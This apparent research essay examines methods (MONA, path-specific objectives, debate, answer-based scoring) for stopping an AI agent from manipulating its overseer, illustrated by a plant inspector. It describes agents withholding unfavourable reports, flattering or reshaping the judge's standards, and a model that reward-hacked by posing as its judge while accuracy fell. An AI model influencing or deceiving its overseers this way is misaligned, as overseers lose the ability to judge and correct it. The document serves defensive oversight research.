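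Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts thought the move was a blunder until the game showed it was brilliant. The researchers prove that MONA loses nothing if the approval perfectly reflects the best possible plan, and that approval based on how well an expert could expect to do after each action produces an agent at least as good as that expert. How far the agent can surpass people therefore depends on how well they can judge its actions in advance. Because of this loss, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

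Sparing the overseer this work by basing approval on what happens can bring back the agent's reason to influence its judge. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen model finished each task, and the result determined the approval for the rewritten application. The hidden signals returned because the model in training learned to influence the frozen one through its tone. At the plant, an overseer who waited to see whether the inspector signed would also bring back the original incentive. Asking a group of skilled forecasters whether the inspector will sign could do the same, since they might correctly predict that the selective file will work but not mention why.

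MONA also leaves the agent a reason to influence whoever gives the approval. According to Theorem 3.1 of Farquhar and colleagues, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the current approval. If the inspector is the overseer, a flattering report that raises her approval is rewarded immediately. Her standards may stay lower afterwards, even though the agent wasn't rewarded for lowering them. A 200-page safety case submitted as a single step would also give the agent room to influence its reader and then make the statement that the influence prepared the reader to accept. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately. They add that a model might pursue longer plans for reasons that this training didn't create.

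### Leaving the judge out of the calculation

Another approach lets the agent plan ahead but doesn't count any benefit it gets by changing the judge. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe it with a causal influence diagram, like those of Friedl and colleagues. In a diagram of the plant, arrows run from the agent's action to the pipes and to the inspector. Another arrow runs from the pipes to the inspector, because she reads their gauges. Arrows from both the pipes and the inspector lead to the reward.

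An agent can have an incentive to control the inspector only if some chain of arrows runs from its action, through her, to its reward. The designers break every such chain by erasing the arrows that lead into her from the action and the pipes. In place of her actual reaction, they use the one she would have had if the agent had taken a default action, written *ā*. The agent then maximises:

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))

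This is the reward that action *a* would bring if the inspector's state, *Z*, were what the default action would have produced. It uses the same idea as a counterfactual judge but applies it to the agent's reward, and the real inspector still signs the form.

If the default is to send all four reports, the inspector in the calculation gives the plant a 0.30 probability of being safe and refuses to sign. Sending only the favourable reports therefore has a value of −1, and the agent has no reason to do it. But repairing the plant has a value of −6, so the agent has no reason to do that either. A repair is normally worthwhile because it leads the inspector to sign, but the inspector in the calculation never learns of it.

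The designers could fix this by holding the inspector's standards constant while letting her beliefs respond to new evidence. The repair would then be worth 4 again, but selecting the favourable reports would be worth 9 again, because that also works by changing her beliefs. The method is therefore better suited to protecting her standards than her beliefs about the pipes.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call something "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, such as a person's political views. They acknowledge that deciding what to treat as delicate is a difficult ethical choice. Designers also need to predict the inspector's state under the default. Over several steps, they generally can't do this from experiments alone, so they have to simulate her state or make further assumptions. The simplest approximation is to assume she stays as she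 is now.

### Influence by accident

An agent with no incentive to influence the inspector may still do so. Suppose it saves effort by sending only reports under ten pages, and the two unfavourable reports happen to be longer. It gains nothing from her reaction, but she still reads two favourable reports, reaches 0.81 and signs.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found this kind of side effect in a simulated article recommender. Users became more interested in the topics it showed them, and those who liked its recommendations visited more often. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate, so they removed the system's incentive to change them, but they still allowed it to earn users' loyalty. This slowed the change in interests with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept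 showing people what they already liked.

The method is safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, though one bad example can disprove it. An inspector might cope well with advice from many colleagues who want different things, but be badly misled by one agent that happens to send her only short reports.

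An agent may also exploit a change that it had no incentive to cause. In another example by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short one for 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The redesigned agent takes the long path, because its calculation treats the person as still standing there. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. An agent trained this way would not set out to lower the inspector's standards, but would take advantage if the standards dropped for some other reason.

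### An opponent who supplies the missing reports

A regulator could make the influence fail instead of changing how the agent values it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each is rewarded if the judge decides in its favour. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

At the plant, the opponent would argue against the restart. When the agent sends the two favourable reports, the opponent sends the two unfavourable ones. The inspector's odds fall from 4.39 to 0.43, and her probability returns from 0.81 to 0.30. Either unfavourable report alone would have stopped her signing, by lowering her probability to 0.58. The agent has spent 1 on selecting reports and gained nothing, so it does better to repair the plant and let the new evidence support its case.

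The opponent needs access to the records, and it can't produce a report that the agent never wrote. It also earns its reward by preventing a restart whether or not the plant is safe, so it will look for objections to safe plants too.

Early experiments tested a situation like that of the missing reports, because the AI or human advisers could read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that 52% of judges' mistakes with a single adviser involved failing to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of sessions with one adviser and 12% of debates. Most of the errors in debates happened because the side with the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. An opponent could fail in the same way by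 sending the inspector the wrong two pages of an unfavourable report.

Debate helps less when neither side knows anything the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only if the AI criticising an answer was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When the judge changed before the debate

Suppose the agent has spent months teaching the inspector that the tests behind the two unfavourable reports are unreliable. The opponent produces both reports, but the inspector gives them no weight and stays at 0.81. The opponent can still dispute what the agent taught her, for example by showing that the tests have found cracks elsewhere.

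A change in her standards is harder to reverse, because no report can show that the change was a mistake. If she now signs whenever the probability is at least 0.25, she can read all four reports, correctly conclude that the probability is 0.30, and sign.

People with mistaken factual beliefs often benefit from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge specific claims. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points, which could easily have been chance.

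In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied less familiar scientific topics and chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken general view. After reading a debate, people's accuracy on specific questions rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser again produced no improvement.

The researchers also planted true or false beliefs in AI judges through their instructions. These figures are for the judges with false beliefs:

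| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Two of these judges became more attached to the planted belief after hearing both sides. This is the closest experiment to a debate whose judge was influenced beforehand, and the result is discouraging for plans to use AI judges. But the false belief stayed in the judge's instructions throughout, so the model may have been role-playing. The human participants had formed their beliefs themselves, and nobody has shown that debate would undo months of deliberate influence on a person.

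Adding judges helps only if they don't share the same weakness. In Carro and colleagues' study, groups of people whose votes after a debate were weighted by confidence improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. But Voudouris warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that a jury can amplify errors when its members have the same bias. If three inspectors each have an independent 30% chance of error, a majority vote is wrong about 22% of the time. If the agent has trained all three and each is now wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

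### Debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses

A debate can also go wrong because of how the two sides argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, faulty logic or an early framing of the case that its later arguments returned to. Together, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

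Judges were also correct 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. They also told the debaters which techniques to use, so their results don't show that debaters would learn them.

In one training experiment, debaters did learn such techniques, but having an opponent also helped. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. About 90% of its answers contained these comments by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

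When the researchers also trained the same model as a critic, the solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and reached 77.3% with training on the correct answers. This is encouraging because the critic made the false comments less useful without anyone having to detect them.

But the critic also found weaknesses in the judge. With no word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. At the plant, a limit tight enough to prevent such exploitation might leave the opponent unable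 to explain an unfavourable report.

The UK AI Security Institute post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests making debate tolerate some mistakes by the judge. A debate about a plant can be broken into many small questions for people to answer. The opponent may overwrite a small share of the people's answers, such as 1%, and the agent wins only if its argument still holds after these changes. An argument that depends on a few errors should then fail.

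It is hard to decide which questions the 1% refers to. Inspectors might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could steer most of a debate towards the questions inspectors get wrong. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate when nobody knows the right answers. One reply suggested having larger teams with more expertise and time check a sample. The agent would need to have had no influence on these teams, since influence could raise the error rate after someone had measured it.

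### Scoring what people can answer later

All of these methods still use somebody's approval as a reward. Another proposal is to reward an AI for how accurately a person can answer questions after talking to it:

1. The first AI explains a subject to a person, such as what would happen if the plant restarted.
2. A second AI receives a randomly chosen technical question on that subject, with a yes-or-no answer that someone can check. It puts the question into words the person can understand, without talking to her.
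3. The person answers alone.
4. Both AIs earn a reward if her answer is correct.

The first AI doesn't know which question will come up, so it does best to give her a good general understanding. The second does best to ask clearly. To save time, the full procedure could run in only one of every thousand conversations, as long as the first AI can't tell which ones will count.

Suppose the question is whether the plant's pipes will pass an independent pressure test, and 30% of plants with this file would pass. If the inspector reads only the favourable reports, she says yes and is right 30% of the time. She says no after reading all four and is right 70% of the time, so an agent rewarded only for her accuracy would send all four.

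The plant's agent also wants a restart. If a correct answer is worth *w* to it, the complete file has an expected value of 0.7*w*, and the selective file 9 + 0.3*w*. The agent prefers to send the complete file only if *w* is above 22.5. If the test takes place once in a thousand conversations, *w* has to be above 22,500. Repairing the plant improves these figures, because the pipes then pass and yes becomes the right answer. If the repair always works and the inspector knows about it, repairing the plant is worth 4 + *w*, which is more than the selective file is worth once *w* is above about 7.1.

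The main objection is that a person can give the right answer without understanding it. Suppose the right answer is no for 90% of questions that mention a pipe number. The agent could teach the inspector to say no whenever she sees a pipe number, and she would score 90% on those questions while learning nothing about pipes. She would pass on the agent's knowledge but couldn't use it when deciding whether to sign.

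A wide range of unpredictable questions makes this harder, because at some point it is easier to teach her the subject than a long list of rules. Keeping the second AI away from her also stops it from extracting the answer in a way that bypasses her understanding. But the first AI still talks to her freely, so the procedure assumes that the first AI can't take control of her answers.

The questions must also have answers that someone can check, so they can't cover how much risk is acceptable. An agent could therefore teach her everything about the plant, earn a perfect score and still persuade her to accept more risk.

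### Which condition each method removes

None of these methods stops the agent from acting before the verdict, but they affect the other three conditions for prior influence differently:

| Method | Condition it removes or weakens | Influence that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Removes the reward for planning across steps | Influence on the overseer within one step |
| Path-specific objective | Replaces the influenced judge when calculating the reward | Accidental influence on the real judge |
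| Debate | Makes the effect of selected evidence harder to predict and control | Changed standards, and arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses |
| Scoring later answers | None, but makes misleading the judge cost something | Changed standards, and correct answers without understanding |

Some of these methods could make up for each other's weaknesses. A path-specific objective could hold the inspector's standards constant when calculating the agent's reward, while an opponent supplied any missing reports. The agent would then gain nothing from lowering her standards and little from choosing which evidence she sees. The combination would still depend on the opponent having the records and on her standards not changing by accident.

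Debate may itself need myopic training. If the same inspector judges many debates and training rewards the debaters for their results over the whole year, either debater could gain by using an early debate to change how she judges later ones. Myopic training would remove that incentive by rewarding each debate separately. The experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem because its judge was a frozen model, which the debates couldn't change.
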